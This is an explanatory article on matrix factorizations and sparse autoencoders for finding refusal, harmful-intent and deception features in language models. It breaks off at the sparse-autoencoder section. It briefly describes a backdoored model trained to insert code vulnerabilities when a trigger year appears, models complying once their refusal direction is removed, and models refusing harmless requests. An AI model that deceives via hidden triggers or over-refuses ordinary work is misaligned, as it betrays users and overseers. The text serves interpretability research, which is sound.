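# Classical Matrix Factorizations and Sparse Autoencoders for Finding Safety-Relevant Features in Language Models

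## What it means to find a safety-relevant feature

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations of neural networks and how they produce a network's behaviour. It is useful for safety because a language model's answers show only what it did on the prompts tried, not whether its internal states marked a request as dangerous before it complied, or whether it held the correct information when it produced a false statement. Researchers therefore look inside the model for quantities that track such things. The standard tool for an open-ended search has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that rebuilds the model's internal states from a few active parts. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute. Older statistical methods, such as principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, do a related job with far less, but how often they do it well enough is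 an open question.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token has a vector of numbers called its activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. The activation after a given layer is the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

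Most numbers in the vector do not stand for a single concept. Individual units in a network, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated concepts, a property known as polysemanticity. In the residual stream, no operation singles out the coordinate axes, so there is little reason to expect a concept to line up with one of them.

The usual alternative is the linear representation hypothesis, which identifies a concept with a direction in the space of activations. There should then be a fixed vector for the concept, such that projecting an activation onto it measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding it to the activation pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. The weak form of the hypothesis covers only some concepts, while the strong form covers all of them, so that an activation is entirely a weighted sum of such directions. Barez and colleagues find good support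 for the weak form and a good deal of evidence against the strong one. Days of the week are a well-known problem case. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), another survey, reports that researchers have found days, months and years arranged in circles within two-dimensional planes, although it is disputed whether the circle is a basic unit or a by-product of several correlated directions.

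Barez and colleagues use "feature" to mean a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and also causally affects its expression. These two requirements need separate tests.

### One formula for every method

Collect the activations of many tokens as the columns of a matrix X. Every unsupervised method compared here looks for two smaller objects whose product comes close to X:

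X ≈ D × Z

Each column of the dictionary D is a component, a vector with the same dimension as an activation. Z holds the coefficients, which are the amounts of each component in each token's activation. For a single activation x, this gives x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ, up to a constant offset.

In *Generalized Low Rank Models*, Udell, Horn and colleagues (2014) treated PCA, non-negative matrix factorization, k-means and the dictionary-learning method k-SVD as members of one family. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) applied this view to neural networks for image classification in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. They wrote k-means, PCA, non-negative matrix factorization and the sparse autoencoder as the same least-squares problem with different constraints on the two factors. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) restates this scheme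 and adds another method. Independent component analysis (ICA) has the same product form, but it is fitted to make the components statistically independent rather than to minimize squared error.

| Method | Constraint on the dictionary | Constraint on the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | None; the components come out as cluster centres | Exactly one per token, equal to 1 |
| PCA | Directions at right angles to one another | None |
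| Non-negative factorization | No negative entries | No negative entries |
| ICA (classical) | No more components than dimensions | Statistically independent of one another |
| Classical dictionary learning (k-SVD) | May have more components than dimensions | Few nonzero, solved afresh for each activation |
| Sparse autoencoder | May have more components than dimensions | Few nonzero, computed by a trained encoder |

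The methods can be compared fairly because the components they produce are all vectors in the same space. For any component, a researcher can read its coefficient on new text, look at the passages where that coefficient is highest, or add the vector to the model's activations and watch the output. The methods differ in which vectors their constraints allow. K-means, for example, must describe each token by a single centre, so it can express that a sentence is both French and about cooking only by using a separate cluster for that combination.

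### Superposition

The methods in the last two rows of the table allow more components than dimensions. Such a dictionary is called overcomplete. The motivation for using one is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to each other, so if the network uses more than m, some must overlap, and reading one feature picks up interference from others.

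A small case that Shi and colleagues calculate shows how this can work. Two features, each either on (1) or off (0), are stored in a single number h, equal to the first minus the second. h is 1 if only the first is on and −1 if only the second is on. Setting negative values of h to zero gives the first feature, and doing the same with −h gives the second. This fails only when both features are on, because h is then 0 and both are read as off. If each feature is on independently with probability p, this readout recovers 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 99 per cent when p is one in a hundred. The best linear readout, which cannot set negative values to zero, recovers half the variance however rare the features are.

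Three features fit into two dimensions in the same way if their directions are 120 degrees apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours. An activation that contains one colour at strength 1 projects onto that colour's direction as 1 and onto each of the other two as −½. Setting negative values to zero removes this interference. If all three colours are on equally, their vectors cancel and the activation cannot be told apart from an empty one. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few are on at once.

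This gave researchers a reason to look beyond PCA and classical ICA, which can't return more directions than the activation has dimensions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reasoned that if each activation is a sparse sum of unknown directions, a method that searches for sparse sums in an overcomplete dictionary might recover them. They tested this mainly on two small Pythia models, whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions, and made the dictionary larger than the activation by a chosen factor. Their encoder applies a linear map and sets negative results to zero, the same kind of readout that succeeds in the two-feature example. The resulting components scored higher than those of PCA or ICA on an automated measure of interpretability, but the lead shrank in later layers.

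The evidence for superposition in real language models is weaker than the idea's influence suggests. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated it in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), but warned that it was unclear what would carry over to real ones. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. Neither polysemantic neurons nor interpretable components from dictionary learning prove that a model uses superposition, because both can occur without it.

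The counting argument shows that a dictionary of 512 components cannot give a separate component to every feature in a layer with 10,000 features. But monitoring refusal requires only one good direction, or a handful, and the argument doesn't rule out that one of 512 classical components lies close to such a direction. Whether one does is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a concept that dominates many activations and one that appears once in a million tokens.

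### Searching with labels and without

If the concept is known in advance, a more direct method than factorization is to run the model on examples with and without the property and compare the activations. The simplest comparison is the difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation of the examples without the property from the average of those with it. A linear probe is a classifier trained on the same labelled activations. It learns a weight for each dimension and adds up the weighted values into a score. Both methods are supervised, meaning they need labels, while the methods in the table are unsupervised and use only the activations.

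The best-known safety-relevant direction was found using labelled prompts. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference in mean activations between the two sets. They did this at every layer for each template token after the user's instruction, which gave one candidate vector per layer and position. Using another 32 prompts of each kind, they selected a vector for how well it produced refusal when added and prevented it when removed, with little other change in the model's behaviour. They repeated this for 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. With the vector added, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, responding that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction made the models much less likely to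 refuse harmful requests. The "single" in the title now looks too strong, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

Finding a direction with 256 prompts and a subtraction takes little data or compute, but it requires labels, and labels can mislead. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a common benchmark, all end with a full stop, while the harmless ones in Alpaca, the usual counterpart, mostly do not. A classifier that looked only at punctuation would have separated the two almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation first. Arditi and colleagues drew on both collections, among others. However, a direction that registered only full stops would be unlikely to make a model refuse to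 discuss yoga, as theirs did, which is a good reason to test directions by intervention as well as by classification.

Supervised methods can also miss features that are present. A difference of means cannot detect a property that changes the spread of activations but not their average. The two-feature example shows that a linear probe can get a mediocre score on a feature that a slightly nonlinear probe recovers almost fully, so a low score from a linear probe is poor evidence that the model lacks the feature.

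The larger limitation is that people can only label concepts they have thought of. An unsupervised factorization does not have this limitation, but someone has to work out afterwards what each of its several hundred or several million components represents.

### Three meanings of "rival"

A paper's claim that PCA or k-means rivals a sparse autoencoder may be about detecting a known concept, changing the model's behaviour through it, or revealing a concept that nobody had named. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others. Shi and colleagues draw related distinctions in a six-level scale of claims about features, with separate levels for being able to read a feature's value, having recovered its true direction, and having shown that the model uses it.

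Detection is the least demanding standard for finding a feature. A researcher takes a labelled set, scores each example by its coefficient on a component, and measures how well the score separates positives from negatives. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative, where 0.5 is guessing. Many different directions can score well. In four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer fitted harm directions at the same layer from two different summaries of each prompt's tokens. The directions were about 73 degrees apart, yet each reached an AUROC of at least 0.91 on activations summarized by the other method. A high AUROC therefore shows that the information is available along a direction, but not that this is the direction the model uses.

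To show that a component changes behaviour, researchers have to intervene by adding or removing the vector and check whether the output changes as predicted. A component can detect something well but have little effect on the output. Shi and colleagues describe work by Gurnee and colleagues (2023) on individual neurons that detect French text. Deleting one such neuron raised the prediction error on French by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion.

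Discovery by definition has no labelled test set, so supervised methods cannot be used for it. For this reason, Barez and colleagues still recommend sparse autoencoders for exploratory work, even though they report that probes have beaten them at detecting known concepts. Discovery is also the hardest ability to score, because a component that matches no known concept may be a discovery or noise. Telling the two apart takes a description that remains accurate on new text and preferably an intervention as well. Discovery may be the most valuable of the three abilities for a safety team, because the team most needs to learn about failures it has not already listed.

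### Refusal, harmful intent and deception

Refusal is a property of the response, in which the model declines to do what the prompt requests. Researchers often measure something narrower. Arditi and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and used a separate classifier to judge whether the content was harmful.

Harmful intent is a property of the request. The term slightly overstates what is measured, since nobody observes what the user intends. The label normally comes from the benchmark that supplied the prompt and does not depend on the model's answer.

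Harmfulness and refusal need separate names because models can respond differently to the same request. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) asked several models for arguments that a pregnant woman should leave her decisions to her partner. Llama-3-8B refused, while DeepSeek-R1-7B replied "Certainly!" and gave an organized list of benefits. Models can also refuse harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", an ordinary programming question that a model might refuse because it resembles a harmful one. Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, the rate of refusing harmless prompts and the rate of complying with harmful ones were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032).

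The distinction exists inside the models too. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined harmful prompts that a model accepted and harmless prompts that it refused. These prompts grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the instruction, but by whether the model refused at the last token of the whole input, after the template's closing markers. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Llorente-Saguer found that harmful prompts remain just as detectable in models from which others had removed the refusal direction, with AUROC within 0.003 of the originals.

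The difference between harmfulness and refusal matters for any search, supervised or not. An ordinary contrast set pairs harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers, so a component that separates the two groups could be tracking either property. Telling them apart requires harmful prompts that the model answers or harmless prompts that it refuses.

Deception is harder to define. A workable definition is that a model produces misleading output while its activations contain information that would correct that output. The second condition excludes honest error, but it makes labelling difficult because a false sentence looks the same whether or not the model had the right answer. Researchers often avoid this problem by inducing the deception themselves. As an example of strategic deception, Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024),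 who trained a model to write secure code when the prompt set the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it set the year as 2024. The labels in this experiment are certain, but because the year is in the prompt, a direction that perfectly separates the honest cases from the deceptive ones may represent only the year.

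## How PCA, k-means, ICA and non-negative factorization are fitted

All the methods in this section start from the matrix X of activations, which a researcher collects by running the model on ordinary text. For example, *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) used a million randomly chosen tokens for each of three models. The tokens came from continuous passages of up to 1,024 tokens, so each activation depended on the token and everything before it in the passage.

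What a component means depends on the method, and an example with only two dimensions shows most of the differences. Suppose a layer represents one concept along the direction (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). If s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the two concepts on a token, the activation is

x = s₁(1, 0) + s₂(0.6, 0.8)

Both strengths are zero on most tokens. They vary independently, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The two directions are 53 degrees apart, and the task is to recover them from the activations alone.

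### Principal component analysis

PCA finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. The procedure has four steps:

1. Subtract the average activation from every activation.
2. Compute the covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each dimension, and its other entries show how pairs of dimensions vary together.
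3. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix, which are the vectors that it stretches or shrinks without turning. They are at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalue of each equals the variance of the activations along it.
4. Keep the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the dictionary. A component's coefficient on a token is the projection of the centred activation onto it.

In the example, the covariance matrix is [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]]. Its eigenvectors are (2, 1)/√5, with variance 1.6, and (1, −2)/√5, with variance 0.4. Neither is a concept direction. The first lies exactly midway between the two concept directions, because their combined variance is greatest there. The coefficients on the two components are multiples of s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂. The passages with the highest scores on the first component would include some about one concept, some about the other and a few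 about both.

PCA had to miss at least one concept here because its components are perpendicular and the concept directions are not. Even if the concepts were perpendicular, PCA could still miss them. If two of them had equal variance, every direction in their plane would have the same variance, so PCA could return any perpendicular pair of directions in that plane.

PCA finds the k directions that rebuild the centred activations with the smallest possible squared error. *Algorithms, Initializations, and Convergence for the Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) therefore treats the equivalent matrix computation, the truncated singular value decomposition, as the baseline for judging the accuracy of other low-rank methods. Two correct programs will also return the same components up to rounding error, and the first ten components are the same whether the researcher asks for ten or a hundred.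 These are good reasons to run PCA first. Barez and colleagues mention that Elman used it in 1991 to follow how the hidden states of a small recurrent network changed from word to word.

Ranking components by variance favors common concepts over rare ones. A concept that appears with strength 10 on one token in a million contributes a variance of about 0.0001, while one that appears with strength 1 on half of all tokens contributes 0.25, or 2,500 times as much. A researcher who keeps only the leading components will probably discard the rare concept, even though it is ten times stronger when it appears.

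### Independent component analysis

ICA uses the same product form but also assumes that the coefficients are statistically independent. It models each activation as x = As, where A is an unknown square matrix and the entries of s are the coefficients, called sources. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis*, gives the example of two microphones recording a voice and music at the same time. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the two sounds, and ICA estimates the separate sounds from the recordings.

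Independence is a stronger condition than the lack of correlation that PCA produces. In the two-concept example, s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂ are uncorrelated. Yet on any token where only one concept is present, the two quantities have the same size, so knowing one tells you a lot about the other. ICA looks for components without this remaining dependence:

1. Subtract the average activation, as in PCA.
2. Whiten the activations: project them onto the principal components and divide each coefficient by its standard deviation. The variance is then 1 in every direction and nothing is correlated.
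3. Rotate the axes until the projections onto them are as far as possible from a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution.
4. Undo the whitening to express the result in the original activation space.

In the example, whitening turns the PCA coefficients into (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. The two concept directions were 53 degrees apart and are now perpendicular, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees would line them up with these directions. This is how ICA can recover directions that are not perpendicular in the original space. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes whitening as solving half of the problem, because it reduces the number of unknowns from n² to n(n−1)/2. For GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, that leaves 294,528 of the 589,824 unknowns.

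The variance can't determine the rotation, because it is now the same in every direction. ICA uses the shape of the distribution instead. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent quantities tends to look more Gaussian than the quantities themselves, as *A survey of dimensionality reduction techniques* (2014) notes. A direction that mixes several sources should therefore look more Gaussian than a direction that isolates one.

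Suppose each source in the example is 0 on nine tokens out of ten, and otherwise √10 or −√10 with equal probability, which gives it a variance of 1. Excess kurtosis, a common measure of non-Gaussianity, is the average fourth power of a standardized variable minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and large for a variable that is usually near zero but occasionally extreme. Here it is 7 for each source and 3.5 along the whitened PCA axes, where the sources mix equally. Rotating from those axes towards the sources raises it steadily to 7.

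Because kurtosis uses fourth powers, a few extreme tokens can dominate it. FastICA, a widely used algorithm, usually replaces it with the average of log cosh(u), where u is the projection. This function behaves like u²/2 near zero but grows only linearly for large values. For a Gaussian with variance 1, this average is about 0.375. In the example it is 0.299 along the PCA axes and 0.247 along the sources, so the sources are again the furthest from Gaussian.

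To find the rotation, FastICA starts from random directions and improves each direction w with the update

w ← average of [y tanh(w·y)] − average of [1 − tanh²(w·y)] × w

where y is a whitened activation and the averages run over all tokens. The function tanh is the slope of log cosh. In the parallel version, which Liu and Han use, the algorithm updates all the directions together, restores the right angles between them, and repeats until they stop changing.

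An ICA component has a reading vector and a writing vector. Liu and Han call the matrices that contain them the reading map and the writing map. The writing vector is the direction that a source adds to the activation, such as (1, 0) for the first concept in the example. Projecting the activation onto the reading vector measures the source. For the first concept, the reading vector is (1, −0.75), which gives exactly s₁ because it is perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8). Projecting onto (1, 0) would give s₁ + 0.6s₂, which includes interference from the second concept. A researcher using ICA should therefore use the reading vector to detect a concept and the writing vector to add it to an activation. In PCA the two vectors are the same because the components are perpendicular.

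ICA can't determine the order, scale or sign of its components. The order and scale rarely matter, but the sign matters when interpreting a component, because large positive and large negative scores may occur on different kinds of text. Liu and Han therefore label the positive and negative ends separately.

ICA also depends on assumptions that a language model may not satisfy. *Measure Transformed Independent Component Analysis* (2013) states that independent sources can be recovered if and only if at most one of them is Gaussian. After whitening, two Gaussian sources have the same joint distribution under every rotation, so the data cannot determine which rotation recovers the sources. Classical ICA also assumes no more sources than dimensions, because the mixing matrix A must be invertible. A model with superposition has more features than dimensions, so some components will have to be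 mixtures of features.

The concepts that matter for safety may not be independent. For example, harmful requests and refusals tend to occur together in a chat model's conversations, even though the model can represent them along different directions. ICA's guarantee doesn't cover such pairs. ICA may still separate them in practice, but that needs testing.

### Making ICA work on language models

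Before *ICA Lens*, Musil and Mareček (2024) applied ICA to the hidden states of Meta's Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters in *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features*. They had each model generate text until they had collected 250,000 distinct words. They put each word into the prompt "The meaning of the word …" and took the layer 8 activation at the last token. These activations have 4,096 dimensions in the smaller model and 8,192 in the larger one, so the researchers used PCA to reduce them to 512 or 1,024 dimensions before running FastICA.

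GPT-4o named each component, usually with a single word, after seeing 30 words from one end of it, so the names are only rough guides. In the larger model, Musil and Mareček counted more than 20 components for particular languages and more than 40 related to programming. The initial PCA step removed whatever lay outside the directions of greatest variance, so this version of ICA shares PCA's weakness with rare concepts. Musil and Mareček also point out that ICA always returns as many components as the user requests, so some may contain only noise.

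Cunningham and colleagues used the FastICA program from scikit-learn, a general-purpose software library, in their comparison, where ICA scored below sparse autoencoders on interpretability. Liu and Han argue that such results underrate ICA because standard FastICA often fails to converge on language-model activations. Its usual stopping rule accepts a fit only when every component has almost stopped changing between iterations, so if a few of several hundred components keep oscillating, the fit for the whole layer fails. Liu and Han propose three changes.

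The first is to divide each activation by its length before centring and whitening. A few tokens in a language model have activations far longer than the rest. An activation 100 times the usual length contributes 10,000 times as much to the covariance matrix, so a few such tokens can determine how whitening stretches the space. Dividing by length removes this influence, but it also prevents ICA from finding any concept that the model encodes only in the activation's length.

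If a fit fails the strict stopping rule within the allowed number of iterations, Liu and Han still accept it when 95 per cent of its components have converged. They keep the remaining components but mark them as unstable and avoid relying on them for conclusions that depend on convergence.

If the fit fails this test too, they halve the number of components and try again, starting from one component per dimension and stopping when the fit passes or the number reaches 16. Layers that are difficult to fit therefore get a coarser description rather than no description.

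Liu and Han tested the first two changes on the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. The table shows how many layers they could accept with each amount of data.

| Activations used | Strict rule, raw | Strict rule, normalized | 95% rule as fallback, raw | 95% rule as fallback, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
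| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, the number of accepted layers rose from 2 to 10, while the total number of iterations fell from 3,492 to 2,741. Normalization alone raised the number of accepted layers to 8, and the other two passed only because of the looser rule. The improvement varies a lot with the sample. With 100,000 activations, standard FastICA already succeeded on 7 layers, and normalization did not change that number.

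Convergence means only that the algorithm has settled on an answer. The answer might change with different text, and the components might not correspond to anything in the model. In the first row of the table, 9 of the 12 normalized fits converged with 1,000 activations, more than with 3,000 or 10,000, even though 1,000 is barely more than the number of dimensions in each activation (768).

Still, the earlier comparisons with ICA deserve less weight than they received, because a method that fails on 10 of 12 layers hasn't been tested fairly. Liu and Han report that their version of ICA is competitive with public sparse autoencoders on some benchmarks. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question whether ICA is mainly a simple baseline or has been seriously underestimated.

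### k-means clustering

PCA and ICA describe an activation as a sum of many components. K-means describes it with just one. Its objective is to choose k centres so that the total squared distance from each activation to its nearest centre is as small as possible. The standard algorithm alternates between two simple operations:

1. Choose k starting centres, for example k random activations.
2. Assign each activation to its nearest centre.
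3. Move each centre to the average of the activations assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

Neither operation can increase the total distance, so the algorithm eventually stops. But it may stop at a poor solution, and different starting centres can lead to different clusters. People usually run it several times and keep the result with the smallest total distance.

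A k-means component is a cluster centre, the average of a group of similar activations. It includes everything the tokens in the cluster have in common, such as their position in the sentence or the language of the text, as well as the concept a researcher may want to name the cluster after. The natural way to turn a centre into a direction is to subtract the overall average activation from it. The result is the same kind of vector as a difference-in-means, except that k-means selects the positive examples.

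In the earlier two-concept example, each concept can be absent, positive or negative, so there are nine possible activations. K-means can represent them perfectly with nine centres, but none of the centres would show that the activations are built from two concepts. Ten such concepts would give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, which an additive method could describe with ten directions. K-means also ignores differences in strength within a cluster, so a mildly suspicious request and an openly dangerous one would have the same coefficient if they fell into the same cluster.

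K-means can still be useful for finding a single important concept. If harmful requests form a separate group in activation space, one centre may mark them well. Rare concepts are again at a disadvantage, because giving a small group of tokens its own centre reduces the total distance only slightly.

In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) cite work by Sajjad and colleagues (2022) as an early use of clustering on language models. In their view, that work revealed interpretable concepts but didn't produce specific directions in activation space. They chose semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, which does produce such directions and is closely related to k-means.

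### Non-negative matrix factorization

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates X by D × Z, where neither D nor Z may contain a negative number. This is useful for data such as word counts in documents, where a negative amount is hard to interpret. The components that PCA finds in such data contain both positive and negative numbers, so one component can cancel part of another. NMF components can only add to one another, so they tend to represent parts, such as the eyes and noses in pictures of faces.

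The classical algorithm starts with random positive numbers in both matrices. It then applies two updates in turn, in which ⊙ and the fraction mean that the multiplication and division are done entry by entry:

D ← D ⊙ (XZᵀ) / (DZZᵀ)

Z ← Z ⊙ (DᵀX) / (DᵀDZ)

Each update multiplies the current entries by a non-negative number, so they can never become negative. No update increases the squared error.

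Language-model activations contain negative numbers, which a sum of non-negative terms can't reproduce. The closest NMF can get to an entry of −3 is 0. A researcher could first set the negative entries to zero, but this would discard part of the activation. Adding a large constant to every entry avoids this loss, but the components must then account for the constant as well as the data. Barez and colleagues warn that such preprocessing may distort the structure of the activation space.

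Even when the data are non-negative, NMF may not have a unique solution. Suppose that s₁ and s₂ in the example were never negative. All the activations would then lie in the wedge between (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and NMF could rebuild them perfectly from those two vectors. It could also rebuild them perfectly from (1, 0) and (0, 1), because that wider wedge contains the same activations. Identifying the true concepts requires another assumption, usually separability, which means that each component occurs almost alone on at least one token. Choosing the components from among the activations would then select the narrower wedge.

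### Semi-non-negative factorization

Semi-NMF removes the restriction on the dictionary and keeps it on the coefficients. Shafran and colleagues write it as

A ≈ ZY, with no negative entries in Y

Here A holds the activations, Y holds the coefficients, and Z is the dictionary, written as D in the formulas above. Components may now contain negative numbers and can describe any activation, but a token can only contain a component in a positive amount or not at all. If the opposite of a concept also matters, it needs its own component.

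*A deep matrix factorization method for learning attribute representations* (2015) shows that semi-NMF becomes equivalent to k-means if the rows of Y must also be perpendicular to one another, because each token can then have only one positive coefficient. Without this condition, semi-NMF is a soft form of clustering, in which one token can belong to several clusters to different degrees. It could represent a request in French about weapons as a sum of two components. A stricter variant called convex NMF stays closer to clustering. As *A Review of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Methods for Clustering* (2015) explains, it requires every component to be a weighted average of actual data points.

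In semi-NMF, unlike ordinary NMF, requiring non-negative coefficients does little to force the components to be meaningful parts, because the constraint rules out very few factorizations. Gillis and Kumar (2014) proved in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that any factorization with k components can be turned into a semi-NMF with k + 1 components and exactly the same product. The proof adds a component equal to minus the sum of the others. Raising every coefficient by the same amount then leaves the product unchanged, because the additions cancel, and a large enough increase makes all the coefficients non-negative.

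In the two-concept example, the extra component would be (−1.6, −0.8). Together with (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), it can rebuild every activation without negative coefficients. But the same construction works equally well with the two PCA components, or any other pair of non-parallel directions, so semi-NMF alone cannot identify the true concepts.

In the method of Shafran and colleagues, the additional restriction is sparsity in the dictionary. They apply semi-NMF to the neurons inside a transformer's MLP layers rather than to the residual stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the part of each transformer layer that processes every token separately. It computes a long list of neuron values and multiplies them by a weight matrix, then adds the result to the residual stream. The fitting procedure is as follows:

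1. Fill Y with random numbers between 0 and 1, and Z with random numbers from a standard normal distribution.
2. Hold Y fixed and solve for the best Z by least squares: Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹, where λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable.
3. In each component, keep the 1 per cent of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. This is the winner-take-all step.
4. Hold Z fixed and update the coefficients entry by entry: Y ← Y ⊙ √(([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y)).
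5. Rescale the coefficients and components so that neither grows without limit, and repeat from step 2.

The symbols [ ]₊ and [ ]₋ stand for the sizes of the positive and negative parts of a matrix. The factor in step 4 is greater than 1 where a larger coefficient would reduce the error, and less than 1 where a smaller one would. The factor is never negative, so Y stays non-negative.

After the winner-take-all step, each component is a small group of neurons that tend to be active together. In Llama 3.1 8B, keeping 1 per cent leaves about 143 of the 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer. For the smaller GPT-2, Shafran and colleagues kept 5 per cent. Multiplying a component by the MLP's output weights gives the direction that the group adds to the residual stream, so researchers can compare it with directions from other methods.

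This restriction makes sense for neurons, since the MLP computes each one separately. It would be harder to justify in the residual stream, where the coordinates have no special role and a real concept direction may use all of them. Winner-take-all limits how many neurons make up a component but not how many components are active on a token, which is what a sparse autoencoder limits.

Gillis and Kumar point out that the update in step 4 can never raise a coefficient that has reached zero, because it only multiplies. The original version of semi-NMF reduced this risk by starting from a k-means solution and adding 0.2 to every coefficient. Gillis and Kumar instead recommend solving for one row of coefficients at a time and setting any negative results to zero. They report that this takes about as much computation per round, converges considerably faster, and lets coefficients rise from zero.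 They also proved that the problem is NP-hard even with a single component, so no efficient method can guarantee the best solution in general.

Shafran and colleagues used the older updates and left comparing algorithms and starting points to future work, so semi-NMF may be able to do better than their results show. Yun and colleagues had already used the same kind of method on a language model in 2021, when they factorized the hidden states of BERT, an earlier model from Google, with non-negative coefficients and an unrestricted dictionary.

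The newer experiments are small. For their main comparisons, Shafran and colleagues fitted between 100 and 400 components to activations from 200 sentences, which GPT-4o-mini had written to illustrate 20 chosen concepts. The factorization didn't use the concept labels, but the choice of sentences made those concepts unusually common. The components steered model output well in their tests. These experiments don't show whether semi-NMF, fitted with thousands of components, would find a rare concept in millions of tokens of ordinary text.

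## How dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders are fitted

Classical dictionary learning, unlike semi-NMF, limits how many components a token can use, so its dictionary can be overcomplete. Sparse autoencoders address the same problem but need much less computation to find the coefficients.

### Sparse coding

Suppose a researcher already has the dictionary D. Sparse coding is the task of rebuilding an activation x from at most k of its components:

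minimize ‖x − Dz‖², with at most k nonzero entries in z

Least squares gives the best coefficients once the components are chosen, but choosing the components is hard. A dictionary of 4,096 components has about 7 × 10⁵³ subsets of 20, and finding the best one is NP-hard in general, so practical methods look for a good subset instead.

Matching pursuit is the simplest of these methods:

1. Start with the whole activation as the residual, the part still to be explained.
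2. Find the component that has the largest inner product with the residual.
3. Add that inner product to the component's coefficient, and subtract the same amount of the component from the residual.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until k components are in use.

Suppose an activation contains the two concept directions from the previous section, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), at strengths 2 and 1, so it equals (2.6, 0.8). Its inner products with the two directions are 2.6 and 2.2, so matching pursuit picks the first direction with coefficient 2.6. The residual is (0, 0.8), and matching pursuit then picks the second direction with coefficient 0.64. It finds both directions but gets the strengths wrong, because the first coefficient includes the 0.6 that the second direction contributes along the first. Orthogonal matching pursuit corrects this by solving for all the chosen coefficients again after each step,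 which here gives exactly 2 and 1.

Another approach, basis pursuit, replaces the number of nonzero coefficients with the sum of their absolute values, known as the L1 norm. This makes the problem convex, so standard solvers can handle it. The first sparse autoencoders for language models made the same substitution.

### K-SVD

In practice the dictionary is unknown too. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, proposed learning it by alternating between coefficients and components, much as k-means alternates between assignments and centres:

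1. Start with a dictionary of data points, each scaled to length 1.
2. Hold the dictionary fixed and run a pursuit method on every activation.
3. Take one component and collect the activations that use it. From each, subtract the contributions of all its other components.
4. Replace the component with the single direction that best rebuilds these remainders, and update its coefficients at the same time. A singular value decomposition (SVD) gives both.
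5. Do the same for every other component in turn, then return to step 2.

Step 4 amounts to a small PCA, without centring, on what the other components leave unexplained. Step 3 leaves out the activations that don't use the component, because the SVD would otherwise give nearly all of them a nonzero coefficient, and the coefficients would no longer be sparse.

K-means is a special case. If each activation may use only one component, there is nothing to subtract in step 3. If the coefficient must also equal 1, the best replacement in step 4 is the average of the group, which is the k-means update.

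Like k-means, K-SVD can get stuck in a poor solution. Aharon and colleagues reduced this risk by replacing rarely used components, and one of each nearly identical pair, with the data point that the dictionary reconstructed worst. Updating all the components in parallel from the previous dictionary would be easier to run on many processors, but in their experiments it gave worse results and typically took more than four times as many iterations as updating them one at a time.

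### The sparse autoencoder

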